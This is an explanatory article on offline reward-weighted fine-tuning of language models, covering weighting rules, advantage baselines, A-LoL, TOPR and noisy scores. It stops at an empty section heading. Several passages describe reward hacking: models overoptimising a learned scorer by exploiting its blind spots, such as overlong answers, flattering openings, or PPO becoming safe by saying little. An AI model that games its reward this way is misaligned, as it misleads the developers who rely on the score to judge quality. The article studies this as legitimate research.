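# Offline reward-weighted training on fixed datasets, and how it holds up when the scores are noisy or can be gamed

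## What it means to train on a fixed, scored dataset

Offline reward-weighted training adjusts a language model using only prompts and responses collected before training begins. Each response has a score, a single number meant to express how good it is, which determines how hard training pushes the model towards that response. Supporters of the method point to its simplicity and stability. Some also argue that it limits the harm a faulty score can do, because the model generates no new responses for the scorer during training.

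### The weighted loss

Given a prompt $x$, a language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, call this distribution a policy. Each response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

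Ordinary fine-tuning takes a set of responses worth imitating and adjusts $\theta$ to raise their log-probability. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Raising any of the three token probabilities brings the log-probability closer to zero.

Now give each response $y_i$ a score $s_i$, and choose a function $w$ that turns scores into weights. The general loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

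$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w(s_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A response with weight 3 contributes three times as much to the gradient as it would with weight 1, and a response with weight 0 contributes nothing. Setting $w = 1$ for every response gives ordinary fine-tuning, and *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes this 1 explicitly in the formula. Filtering, which keeps the responses that pass a test and deletes the rest, is the case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Exponential weighting and other rules are other choices of $w$.

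Suppose a dataset holds four responses to one prompt, each equally common, with weights 0, 1, 1 and 2. A model flexible enough to minimise the loss exactly would give them probabilities of 0, ¼, ¼ and ½. In general, when the weights are non-negative, the loss measures the mismatch between the model and a reweighted copy of the data (*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, 2025). Weighted training is therefore still imitation, but of a dataset in which high-scoring responses are more common than in the original.

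There is also a proof that this kind of imitation raises the expected score. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, take a non-negative score $r$ and use it directly as the weight. Write $\pi_0$ for the distribution that produced the data, and $u$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$. The new model's expected score equals the average of $r \cdot u$ over the old data. Because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$,

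$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \log \pi_\theta] + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The two sides are equal when the new model matches $\pi_0$. Any model that does better than $\pi_0$ on the right-hand side therefore has a higher expected score than $\pi_0$ as well. The same researchers expect the bound to be loose in practice, because $u$ can grow large as the model moves away from the data. And the guarantee covers the score only. If the score is wrong, the proof goes through just the same.

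### Where scores come from

A scorer can be a person, a rule or a model, commonly a reward model or a classifier. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that returns one number, trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. A classifier sorts text into categories and typically returns a probability, such as the probability that a reply is toxic. The two kinds overlap. In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained assistants on fixed data with scores from what they call a classifier, which had learned from human preference labels, as reward models do. For a chatbot trained on Reddit replies, they added up five scoring functions, covering fluency, safety, engagement, the chance of upvotes and variety of wording.

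Each response gets a single weight for its whole length, so training reinforces a bad sentence in a helpful answer as much as the rest of it.

### The online alternative

Online reinforcement learning aims at the same expected score but takes its responses from the model in training. It runs as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Produce one or more responses to each with the current model.
3. Score the responses.
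4. Update the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable.
5. Produce new responses with the updated model, and go back to step 3.

Mukherjee and colleagues point out two practical burdens here: responses must be resampled after every update, and the scorer must be able to evaluate anything the model might produce. The second requirement is also the dangerous one. Suppose a scorer gives high marks to any answer that opens with a compliment, and no existing dataset contains such answers. At step 5 (or step 2, in the first round), the model may produce one by chance. It scores well, the update makes such answers more likely, and the next round contains more of them. After enough rounds, the model has learned to give answers of this kind even though nobody wanted them.

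The result is usually called overoptimisation, meaning that the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to predict the larger model's outputs, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The larger model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

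They plotted these curves against the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the model training starts from. The divergence is zero when the trained model and the reference model agree. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37.

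Gao and colleagues tested online reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods score new responses from the model. Their results are good evidence that a learned scorer can lead a search to worse responses, but they don't show what happens without a search, as in training on a fixed dataset.

### Offline, online and off-policy

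Offline training sends no new responses to the scorer, but off-policy training can. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline training as training on a dataset that is collected once and then left unchanged. Off-policy data comes from any source other than the current version of the model. Fixed data is nearly always off-policy, because the model changes with the first update and the data does not. But off-policy data isn't always fixed, since many off-policy methods keep a store of responses from older versions of the model and add to it during training.

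*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) treats online versus offline and on-policy versus off-policy as two separate dimensions. Its example is Q-learning, a classic algorithm that is both off-policy and online. The term "batch reinforcement learning" is ambiguous. Some people use it to mean offline, while others use it for methods that still gather new data between batches, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns.

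Repeating the cycle of generating data and training on it further blurs the boundary between offline and online training. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), the model generates solutions, a reward function filters them, and the model is fine-tuned on those that pass. The researchers ran this cycle once and described it as a form of offline reinforcement learning, which seems fair, since the data was complete before training started. Repeating the cycle twenty times, though, would amount to a slower form of online training.

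### The case for fixed data, and its price

Intuitively, a fixed dataset puts some limit on how far selection can amplify a scorer's mistakes. The weighted loss includes only responses in the dataset, so a scorer can be wildly wrong about any other response without changing the loss. The effect of mistakes on responses in the dataset depends on the weights those responses receive and how common they are.

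*CroCo* (2026) makes this argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses instead of using weights. It argues that offline DPO uses the reward model as a fixed labeller when the dataset is built, whereas online DPO creates a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases. In a small comparison with one reward model, offline DPO gained roughly 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. This result fits the argument, but it comes from a single comparison that used pairs rather than weights.

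Whatever protection fixed data offers, training on it can produce much worse performance than training online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline, semi-online and fully online training on mathematics with checkable answers and on open-ended instruction following. The online and semi-online versions performed about equally well, and both strongly outperformed the offline methods. The advantage held for the open-ended tasks too, so it was not limited to tasks where a program can verify the answer.

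Weighting cannot add excellent responses to a dataset that has none, and Levine and colleagues therefore place exploration outside the scope of any offline algorithm. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the learner cannot test a guess about an untried action by trying it.

With a fixed dataset, the scorer's mistakes affect the training loss only on responses in the dataset. This protection does not necessarily extend to the finished model's behaviour, because the model produces its own text, which need not resemble the dataset. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that learns from perfect examples but still errs at a small rate ε per step. Over H steps, the best general bound on its expected mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where the model makes more. If training can also collect correct labels for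 the situations the model itself gets into, the bound grows only with Hε. These are worst cases, and a language model need not come near them.

### Three things called noise

Papers on this subject often claim robustness to noise. The word covers three different problems, and a restaurant guide has all of them.

Weighting deals well with poor responses in a dataset when they are scored correctly, because their low scores give them low weights. Baheti and colleagues showed this by training one set of chatbots on 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies and another on 87,000 downvoted ones. Their method discards any response that scores below the reference model's expected score on that prompt, which removed about 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. The best model trained on the downvoted data reached an average score of 3.18 out of 5, against 3.28 for the best trained on the upvoted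 data. The reference models had scored 2.87 and 2.93. However, the same five functions supplied both the training scores and the test results, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the scorer is wrong.

Some scoring errors are random, as when a diner means to tap four stars and taps five. Such errors have nothing to do with the restaurant, and they average out over many diners. In the simple model that Gao and colleagues analyse, where the error is independent of true quality and well behaved, choosing by score still finds better responses on average, though they are not as good as their scores suggest.

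Some diners add a star wherever dessert is free. This error is systematic because it recurs for a recognisable kind of restaurant, and an owner who notices can exploit it by giving away dessert and neglecting the rest of the food. More ratings from the same diners won't correct it. Similarly, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is better without limit. Gao and colleagues give this example and report seeing optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. A scorer has a blind spot when its error is bad enough that a whole kind of bad response consistently scores as good.

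A method can be excellent at ignoring poor examples in a dataset and still have no defence against examples whose scores were inflated by something other than quality. A claim of resilience to noise in a paper's abstract therefore doesn't establish that the method can handle inflated scores.

### From robot arms to language models

The technique is older than large language models. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted robot arms to learn to follow a path without an accurate physical model. Gradient methods were too slow, and random search could produce movements unfit for a real machine. Building on a framework by Dayan and Hinton, they had the arm try motor commands with random variation. They converted each attempt's reward into a positive weight, fitted a new controller by weighted regression, and had the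 arm try again with it. A simulated arm with three degrees of freedom needed about two hours of real-time training, and one with seven trained for about six hours.

So the original method collected fresh attempts during training, and Peters and Schaal reserved offline learning for preparing an initial controller. Their reward was a formula they wrote themselves, and they were not trying to protect against a bad scorer.

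In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced the raw reward in the weight with the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward expected in that situation. They also reused data from earlier versions of the policy. On purely static datasets, their method learned better policies than most of the off-policy algorithms they compared it with. Baheti and colleagues applied advantage weighting to language by treating a whole response as a single action, and Mukherjee and colleagues applied reward weights to whole conversations. In language tasks, the score often came from another trained model, which made it much harder to ignore what happens when that model is wrong.

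Training a model this way requires a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The practitioner first chooses the dataset and the scorer, which means deciding whose responses to include, whether any are good enough to imitate, and what will score them. Next is the rule that turns scores into weights, including how sharply it favours the highest scores. The practitioner then has to decide how far to trust a single noisy rating, look for kinds of bad response that the scorer passes, and estimate how much more common the weighting will make them. They must also decide how far the model may move from the reference model and, if the goal is safety, whether a toxicity or safety classifier is fit to serve as the score. Before release, someone has to judge the model's own responses by some means other than the scorer used in training.

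## Turning scores into training weights

After choosing the dataset and the scorer, the practitioner needs a rule that turns each score into a weight. That rule decides what the trained model imitates. Suppose the responses to a prompt $x$ occur in the data with frequencies $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and the rule gives each response a weight $w(y) \ge 0$. A model flexible enough to minimise the weighted loss exactly will match

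$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,w(y')}.$$

This $q$ is the target distribution, and two rules are easiest to compare by their targets. For example, a prompt might have five equally common answers, scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning gives each answer a 20% share, for an average score of 0.5.

### Filtering and linear weights

A threshold filter sets $w = 1$ when the score is at least a cut-off $\tau$, and $w = 0$ otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, three of the five answers remain with a 33% share each, and the average score rises to 0.7. Filtering needs no special training code, and the scorer only has to put each response on the correct side of $\tau$. But the answer scored 0.9 counts no more than the one scored 0.5, and someone has to choose $\tau$.

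Fine-tuning on a filtered dataset is a crude form of reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse, meaning that most responses earn nothing. This follows from the inequality in the previous section. If $r$ is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the expected score is the probability of producing a response that would pass, and training on the responses that passed raises a lower bound on that probability.

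Linear weighting uses the score itself as the weight, $w = s$, for scores of zero or more. The five answers then get 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4% of the total weight, and the weighted average score is 0.66. This method needs no cut-off, and small differences in score still affect the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues call their linear method ReFit, and argue that filtering wastes information by reducing every score to a yes or no.

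The experiments used question-answering conversations. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempted each question three times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the conversations. ReFit used the ratings as weights, while a rival method, STaR-GATE, fine-tuned only on the highest-rated conversations. On ARC, a set of school science questions, ReFit answered 79% correctly and STaR-GATE 70% when the model had to write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, STaR-GATE led by 80% to 77%. The extra information in the scores seems to help sometimes, but these results don't show that filtering is a bad choice.

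On two other benchmarks, the average GPT-4o rating fell after ReFit training with written reasoning, although the training was supposed to raise it. The rating fell from 5.87 for the untrained model to 5.59 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 5.65 to 4.91 on CoSQL, a database-query task. The proof applies to the expected score over the whole distribution of conversations, so training on a finite sample may not improve scores on new questions. The share of MMLU answers that matched the answer key still rose from 28% to 71%. But GPT-4o's separate rating for choosing the correct answer fell slightly, from 6.57 to 6.43, so much of the apparent gain may have come from giving answers in the expected format.

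Linear weights also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 9 to each of the five scores reduces the top answer's share from 36% to 21%, even though the answers haven't changed. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a related problem: when scores fall between 9 and 10, the gradients are large but don't separate good conversations from bad ones. Their method, SWiFt, standardizes each score by subtracting the mean for conversations sampled from the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. SWiFt had the best accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. But it gives below-average conversations negative weights, so the training objective is no longer a lower bound on the expected score.

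In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), who study systems that recommend items such as films, also object that a linear target mixes quality with popularity. The target is proportional to frequency times score. If a mediocre answer with a score of 0.5 is ten times as common as an excellent one with a score of 0.9, the mediocre answer ends up more than five times as likely as the excellent one. A sharper rule can overcome the difference in frequency.

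### Exponential weights

The usual sharper rule is $w = \exp(s/\lambda)$, where $\lambda > 0$ is the temperature. It comes from a well-defined problem: find the distribution with the highest expected score that stays within a fixed KL divergence of the data. For one prompt, the problem is

$$\max_q \sum_y q(y)\,s(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_y q(y) = 1.$$

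The standard technique attaches a price to each constraint. Let $\lambda$ be the price of moving away from the data, and $\mu$ the price of breaking the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. At the best $q$, a small change in the probability of any answer cannot improve matters, so the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ is zero:

$$s(y) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0.$$

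Solving for $q(y)$ gives $\pi_0(y)\exp(s(y)/\lambda)$ times a constant. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the full solution is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(s(x,y)/\lambda)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\exp(s(x,y')/\lambda).$$

The temperature is therefore the price of drift. A tight limit $\varepsilon$ means a high temperature, and a loose limit means a low one.

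The remaining step is to train a language model to imitate $q$. Minimising the divergence from $q$ to $\pi_\theta$ means minimising $-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the original data, with each response weighted by $\exp(s/\lambda)/Z(x)$. Chidambaram and colleagues, who adapt this derivation from earlier work on robot learning, drop $Z(x)$ and use $\exp(s/\lambda)$ as the weight. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, dropping it doesn't change what a perfectly flexible model learns, but for a real model it changes how much each prompt counts in training relative to the others.

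At $\lambda = 0.5$, the top answer in the example gets 38%, hardly more than under linear weighting. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it gets 86%. A very high temperature takes us back to ordinary fine-tuning, while a temperature near zero leaves only the highest-scoring answer. If the scores are exact, the target's average score is never lower than that of the data for any prompt, as Chidambaram and colleagues prove. (In fact, as $1/\lambda$ increases, the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the target.)

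Exponential weights also give the highest average score for a given divergence from the data. The filter at 0.5 produces a target with a divergence of about 0.51 from the original five answers and an average score of 0.70. An exponential target with the same divergence, with $\lambda$ near 0.23, has an average score of about 0.77. The filter does worse because it gives the answer scored 0.5 the same weight as the one scored 0.9. This guarantee applies to the ideal target, which a trained model may not match.

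### Subtracting a baseline

Many methods replace the score with the advantage, $A(x,y) = s(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the score expected for that prompt. With exponential weights this makes no difference to the ideal target, because

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s - V(x)}{\lambda}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{-V(x)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The last factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it multiplies both the numerator and every term in $Z(x)$, and cancels. Adding 9 to all five scores likewise leaves the exponential shares unchanged. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that estimating $V(x)$ is unnecessary for this kind of problem, which removes one source of error.

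For rules based on the advantage directly, the baseline matters a great deal. Advantage filtering keeps only responses that score above the baseline, and the version here also weights each survivor by its advantage:

$$w = \max(s - V(x),\, 0).$$

With a baseline of 0.5, the five advantages are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Only the two answers with positive advantages get any weight, with shares of 67% and 33%. The cut-off usefully adapts to the prompt, since a response scored 0.5 can be well worth learning from if the question is hard but can make the model worse if it is easy.

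| Answer's score | Filter at 0.5 | Linear | Advantage, negatives dropped | Exponential, λ = 0.5 | Exponential, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 36% | 67% | 38% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 28% | 33% | 26% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 0% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 0% | 11% | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 8% | under 1% |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The averages in the bottom row are only as reliable as the scores. If the answer scored 0.9 is actually the worst of the five, the two rules with the highest averages do the most harm.

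Several well-known algorithms from robotics and games combine exponential weights with an advantage, and differ mainly in how they estimate it. In those settings an action can affect rewards many steps later, so its true value isn't in the data. Peng and colleagues' advantage-weighted regression (AWR) takes the rewards that followed the action and subtracts a learned estimate of the reward expected in that situation. Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) instead trains a critic, a model that predicts future reward from a situation and an action. It compares the critic's prediction for the recorded action with its average prediction for actions the current policy would take. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) makes a similar comparison using a few sampled actions, and can use a weight of zero or one in place of the exponential. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) fits its value estimate using only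 recorded actions, by expectile regression, a version of least squares that weights positive and negative errors differently.

AWAC and CRR can both train on a fixed dataset, but they evaluate a learned critic on actions that the dataset doesn't contain, and the critic can be badly wrong about those. IQL avoids evaluating the critic on such actions, so fixed data gives it more protection. Work on language models usually treats a whole response as one action with one score at the end, so the score replaces the critic's prediction and only the baseline needs estimating.

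### When each prompt has only one response

The five-answer example assumes that the dataset contains several answers to the same prompt, but many datasets don't. A log of user conversations, for instance, normally contains one reply to each message.

With a single response per prompt, the weights have no effect on the ideal solution. Consider a prompt whose only recorded reply has weight $w$. Its contribution to the loss is $-w\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is smallest when the reply has a probability of 1, whether $w$ is 0.01 or 100. In the formula for $q$, the same weight appears above and below the line and disappears. A flexible enough model would learn to reproduce the worst reply in the dataset as faithfully as the best. (A weight of exactly zero removes the prompt from training altogether, leaving the model's behaviour there undetermined.)

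In practice, weighting still affects what a language model learns, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt and training stops long before it has memorised the data. If clear explanations tend to score high across thousands of prompts and evasive ones tend to score low, weighted training pushes the shared parameters towards clear explanations. The model learns what high-scoring replies have in common, including any irrelevant features that raise the score, but it never learns that one reply to a particular prompt would have been better than another.

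The baseline also becomes necessary when each prompt has only one recorded reply. Suppose an easy prompt has an expected score of 0.8 and its reply scored 0.7, while a hard prompt has an expected score of 0.3 and its reply scored 0.5. Exponential weighting on raw scores at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the easy prompt's reply about 7 times the weight of the hard prompt's. Weighting on the advantage instead gives the hard prompt's reply about 20 times the weight of the easy prompt's. Both rules have the same ideal target when there are many replies per prompt, but with one reply each they emphasize very different examples. An estimate of $V(x)$ replaces the missing comparison with other replies to the same prompt, so errors in that estimate directly distort the weights.

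### Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL

The best worked-out method of this kind for language models is Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL, or A-LoL, which Baheti and colleagues designed for datasets with one scored response per prompt. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training data in the ordinary way. This is the reference model.
2. Freeze the reference model and attach a small network that reads a prompt and predicts the score of the model's response. To train this network, have the reference model answer a separate set of validation prompts, and score its answers.
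3. For each training example, subtract the predicted score from the actual score to get the advantage.
4. Delete every example with a negative advantage.
5. Draw examples for training with probability proportional to their advantage.
6. For each one, multiply the ordinary fine-tuning gradient by the advantage and by a clipped importance weight.

Although the method is offline, step 2 sends newly generated text to the scorer. Baheti and colleagues also score the trained model's responses to the validation prompts to decide when training has gone far enough. None of this text enters the training loss, so it cannot create the feedback loop of online training. But choosing among saved versions of a model by score is still a small search for high scores.

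Taken literally, steps 5 and 6 of the published pseudocode sample by advantage and then multiply by it, which makes the effective weight close to the advantage squared. In the five-answer example, this would raise the top answer's share from 67% to 80%. Baheti and colleagues found that sampling by advantage worked better than sampling at random, but part of the benefit may come from the sharper weighting.

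The importance weight in step 6 is the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which compares how likely the response is under the model in training and under the reference model. It corrects for the fact that the data did not come from the current model. As in the previous section's proof, the expected score is the average of $s \cdot u$, here over the reference model's responses. Differentiating it gives

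$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[s \cdot u \cdot \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

A-LoL replaces $s$ with the advantage and uses the training data instead of responses sampled from the reference model. Also setting $u$ to 1 would give ordinary advantage weighting.

The ratio $u$ is multiplied across the tokens of a response, so small changes compound. If each token in a 40-token reply becomes 5% more likely, the reply's ratio is about 7. A-LoL therefore clips the ratio to between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$, and training collapsed without this clipping. The main experiment used $\epsilon = 0.9$, which keeps the ratio between 0.1 and 1.9.

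Baheti and colleagues report that 66% of the whole-response ratios lay above the upper clipping limit and 23% below the lower one. Clipping therefore set the importance weight to either 1.9 or 0.1 for nearly nine responses in ten, with the higher weight going to responses the model had already made more likely.

The four tested versions of A-LoL differ only in this factor. The standard version uses the ratio for the whole response. A-LoL sequence, despite its name, gives each token its own ratio and clips each one separately. About three-quarters of the token ratios stayed within the clipping limits. The "reference-free" version sets the factor to 1, though it still needs the reference model to estimate advantages. A-LoL KL replaces the ratio with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

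### The Helpful and Harmless test

The main experiment used 143,000 training conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Each conversation ends with two possible replies and a human label for the better one. Some conversations contain attempts to draw out harmful answers, and the rest are requests for help. Baheti and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds, starting from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that had already had some training on this data. The weighted methods learned only from the preferred reply in each pair, while DPO used both.

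About a third of the preferred replies had negative advantages, and A-LoL discarded them. Baheti and colleagues examined the 50 with the lowest advantages and judged 26 to be unsafe, another 2 to contain inappropriate opinions, and the rest to be poor. This suggests that A-LoL was right to discard the most negative replies, but it is weak evidence about the other 46,000 or so, many of which presumably had advantages just below zero. The baseline for all of them came from a network trained on only 280 prompts, with one scored response to each.

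An OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters provided the training scores, and a larger one from the same project provided the test scores below.

| Method | Average test score | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| PPO (online) | 48.0 | 16.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Linear weighting | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | 56.4 | 40.7 |
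| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL sequence | 57.6 | 40.1 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

More than half of A-LoL's gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on replies that people had preferred, which raised the score by 7.2 points. Linear weighting added 2.9 points, though this version also sampled by score, which made its effective weights steeper than linear. Switching to advantages added 1.6 points, and including the importance weight or KL penalty added another 0.9 to 1.5.

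DPO had the highest average score, less than a point above A-LoL KL, but its results varied more between seeds, and its replies were much longer and more repetitive. The test scorer was closely related to the training scorer, so the two may well have made some of the same errors, and we can't tell from the table which method gave the best answers.

Baheti and colleagues therefore had people compare each model's replies with the preferred replies in the test set. On safety, A-LoL sequence won 63% of its comparisons, DPO and A-LoL KL each won 54%, and standard A-LoL won 47%. Each method had only 43 to 49 judged items, so the gap between A-LoL sequence and DPO is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The gap is more convincing if ties count as successes, at 78% against 58%, but A-LoL sequence is still the best of three A-LoL variants on fewer than 50 items. On helpfulness, with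 127 to 138 items per method, A-LoL won 54% and DPO won 48%. According to the paper's abstract, people rated A-LoL models as safer and more helpful than the baselines, which is a generous reading of these numbers.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the online method in the comparison, scored 48.0 despite training for 2.6 times as many steps and taking almost six times as long. Its replies were very short. It did as well as A-LoL on the conversations that tested harmlessness but scored far lower on requests for help, so it seems to have learned to be safe by saying little. Baheti and colleagues take this as evidence that online training needs a better starting model and a better-calibrated scorer than offline training does. They may be right, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that online methods did much better than offline ones. Baheti and colleagues also tuned PPO's settings on a single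 seed before using them for all three, so poorly chosen settings would have worsened the results of every run.

### Tighter bounds and negative weights

In A-LoL, the importance weight enters through the gradient. It can also repair a weakness in ordinary reward-weighted training, whose lower bound on the expected score gets looser as the model moves away from the data. Let $\pi_k$ be a recent copy of the model. Applying the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ to the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_k$, instead of to $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$, gives for any non-negative score

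$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0}\, r \log\pi_\theta\right] + C_k,$$

where $C_k$ does not depend on $\theta$. The two sides are now equal when the model matches its recent copy, so the bound stays close to the truth as training proceeds. The price is the ratio $\pi_k/\pi_0$, which can become very large or very small on long responses, as A-LoL's does.

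Qin and Springenberg propose an importance-weighted form of fine-tuning that optimises a tighter bound in this way, and extend it to data with quality scores. They report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. That is 20 correct answers on a test of only 30 problems, and we can't tell from the score alone how much the importance weights contributed. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* examines a related technique, dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to it. Dynamic fine-tuning improved results in some areas of reasoning but was unstable on other tasks.

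All the rules in the five-answer table assign non-negative weights, so the most they can do with a bad response is exclude it from training. A negative weight trains the model to make a response less likely. This uses data that a filter would discard, but a plain negative weight can also badly damage the model because the loss has no lower bound.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, or TOPR, multiplies the weight of each negative example by the importance weight $u$, clipped to between 0 and 1, and leaves positive examples at their ordinary weight. When the model is half as likely to produce a bad answer as it was at the start, training pushes against that answer half as hard, and at a hundredth of the original probability it hardly pushes at all. A good answer that becomes unlikely keeps its full weight, so training can still recover it.

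The TOPR paper tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and each solution scored +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it wasn't. Training with plain negative weights worked well at first, but the model eventually produced mostly unusable output. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR.

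The baseline has yet another role here. With scores of ±1, subtracting a baseline $c$ gives correct answers a weight of $1 - c$ and wrong ones a weight of $-(1 + c)$. If a proportion $p$ of the answers are correct, their effective share of the training signal is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}.$$

When half the dataset is correct, a baseline of 0.8 reduces this share to 10%. Accuracy was highest when the effective share was about 10% to 20%, and fell markedly above 50%. So although the baseline cancels out of the ideal exponential target, it can determine whether training with signed weights is mainly imitation or avoidance.

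TOPR used a scorer that was nearly always right, because a program can check the final answer to a maths problem. With a less reliable scorer, negative weights make scoring mistakes more harmful. If a good response gets a low score by mistake, a non-negative rule only reduces its influence on training, whereas a negative weight trains the model to avoid it.

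## What random errors in the scores do

Baheti and colleagues call A-LoL "resilient to noise" because it trains only on responses with positive advantages. Their evidence includes the Reddit experiment, in which training on downvoted replies (vote totals of −6 or lower) worked almost as well as training on upvoted ones (66 or higher).

But the votes only determined which of the two datasets each reply went into. The training scores came from functions that rated the text itself, so an unpopular reply could still score high. The same functions were also used to measure the test results, so no training score was wrong by the experiment's own standard. Most of the small gap between the two best models came from their scores for predicted chance of upvotes.

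A second experiment also shows A-LoL filtering out poor responses rather than coping with wrong scores. It used Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which the responses should stick to supplied facts. Earlier research had found that only 24% of the responses did. A-LoL gave negative advantages to 39% of this data, but to only 10% of FaithDial, a version in which people had rewritten the unfaithful responses. Testing the effect of wrong scores would require corrupting the scores while leaving the responses unchanged.

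### Linear weights

Suppose each response has a true score $s$, but the dataset records $\hat{s} = s + \xi$, where $\xi$ is a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with what the response contains. Under linear weighting, the average weight is still $s$, so the average training gradient is also correct:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \hat{s}_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right] = \sum_i s_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

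A random error may give any single reply far too much weight, but across thousands of similar replies, the overrated and underrated ones roughly cancel out. They would not cancel if training continued until the model memorised individual replies.

If weights must not be negative, clipping negative scores to zero causes a small bias towards the worst responses. Suppose a response has a true score of 0.1 and the errors are Gaussian (bell-curve) with a standard deviation of 0.3. Many recorded scores will then fall below zero. Clipping cuts off the large negative errors but keeps the large positive ones, so the average weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. The average weight of a response with a true score of 0.9 hardly changes.

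### Exponential weights

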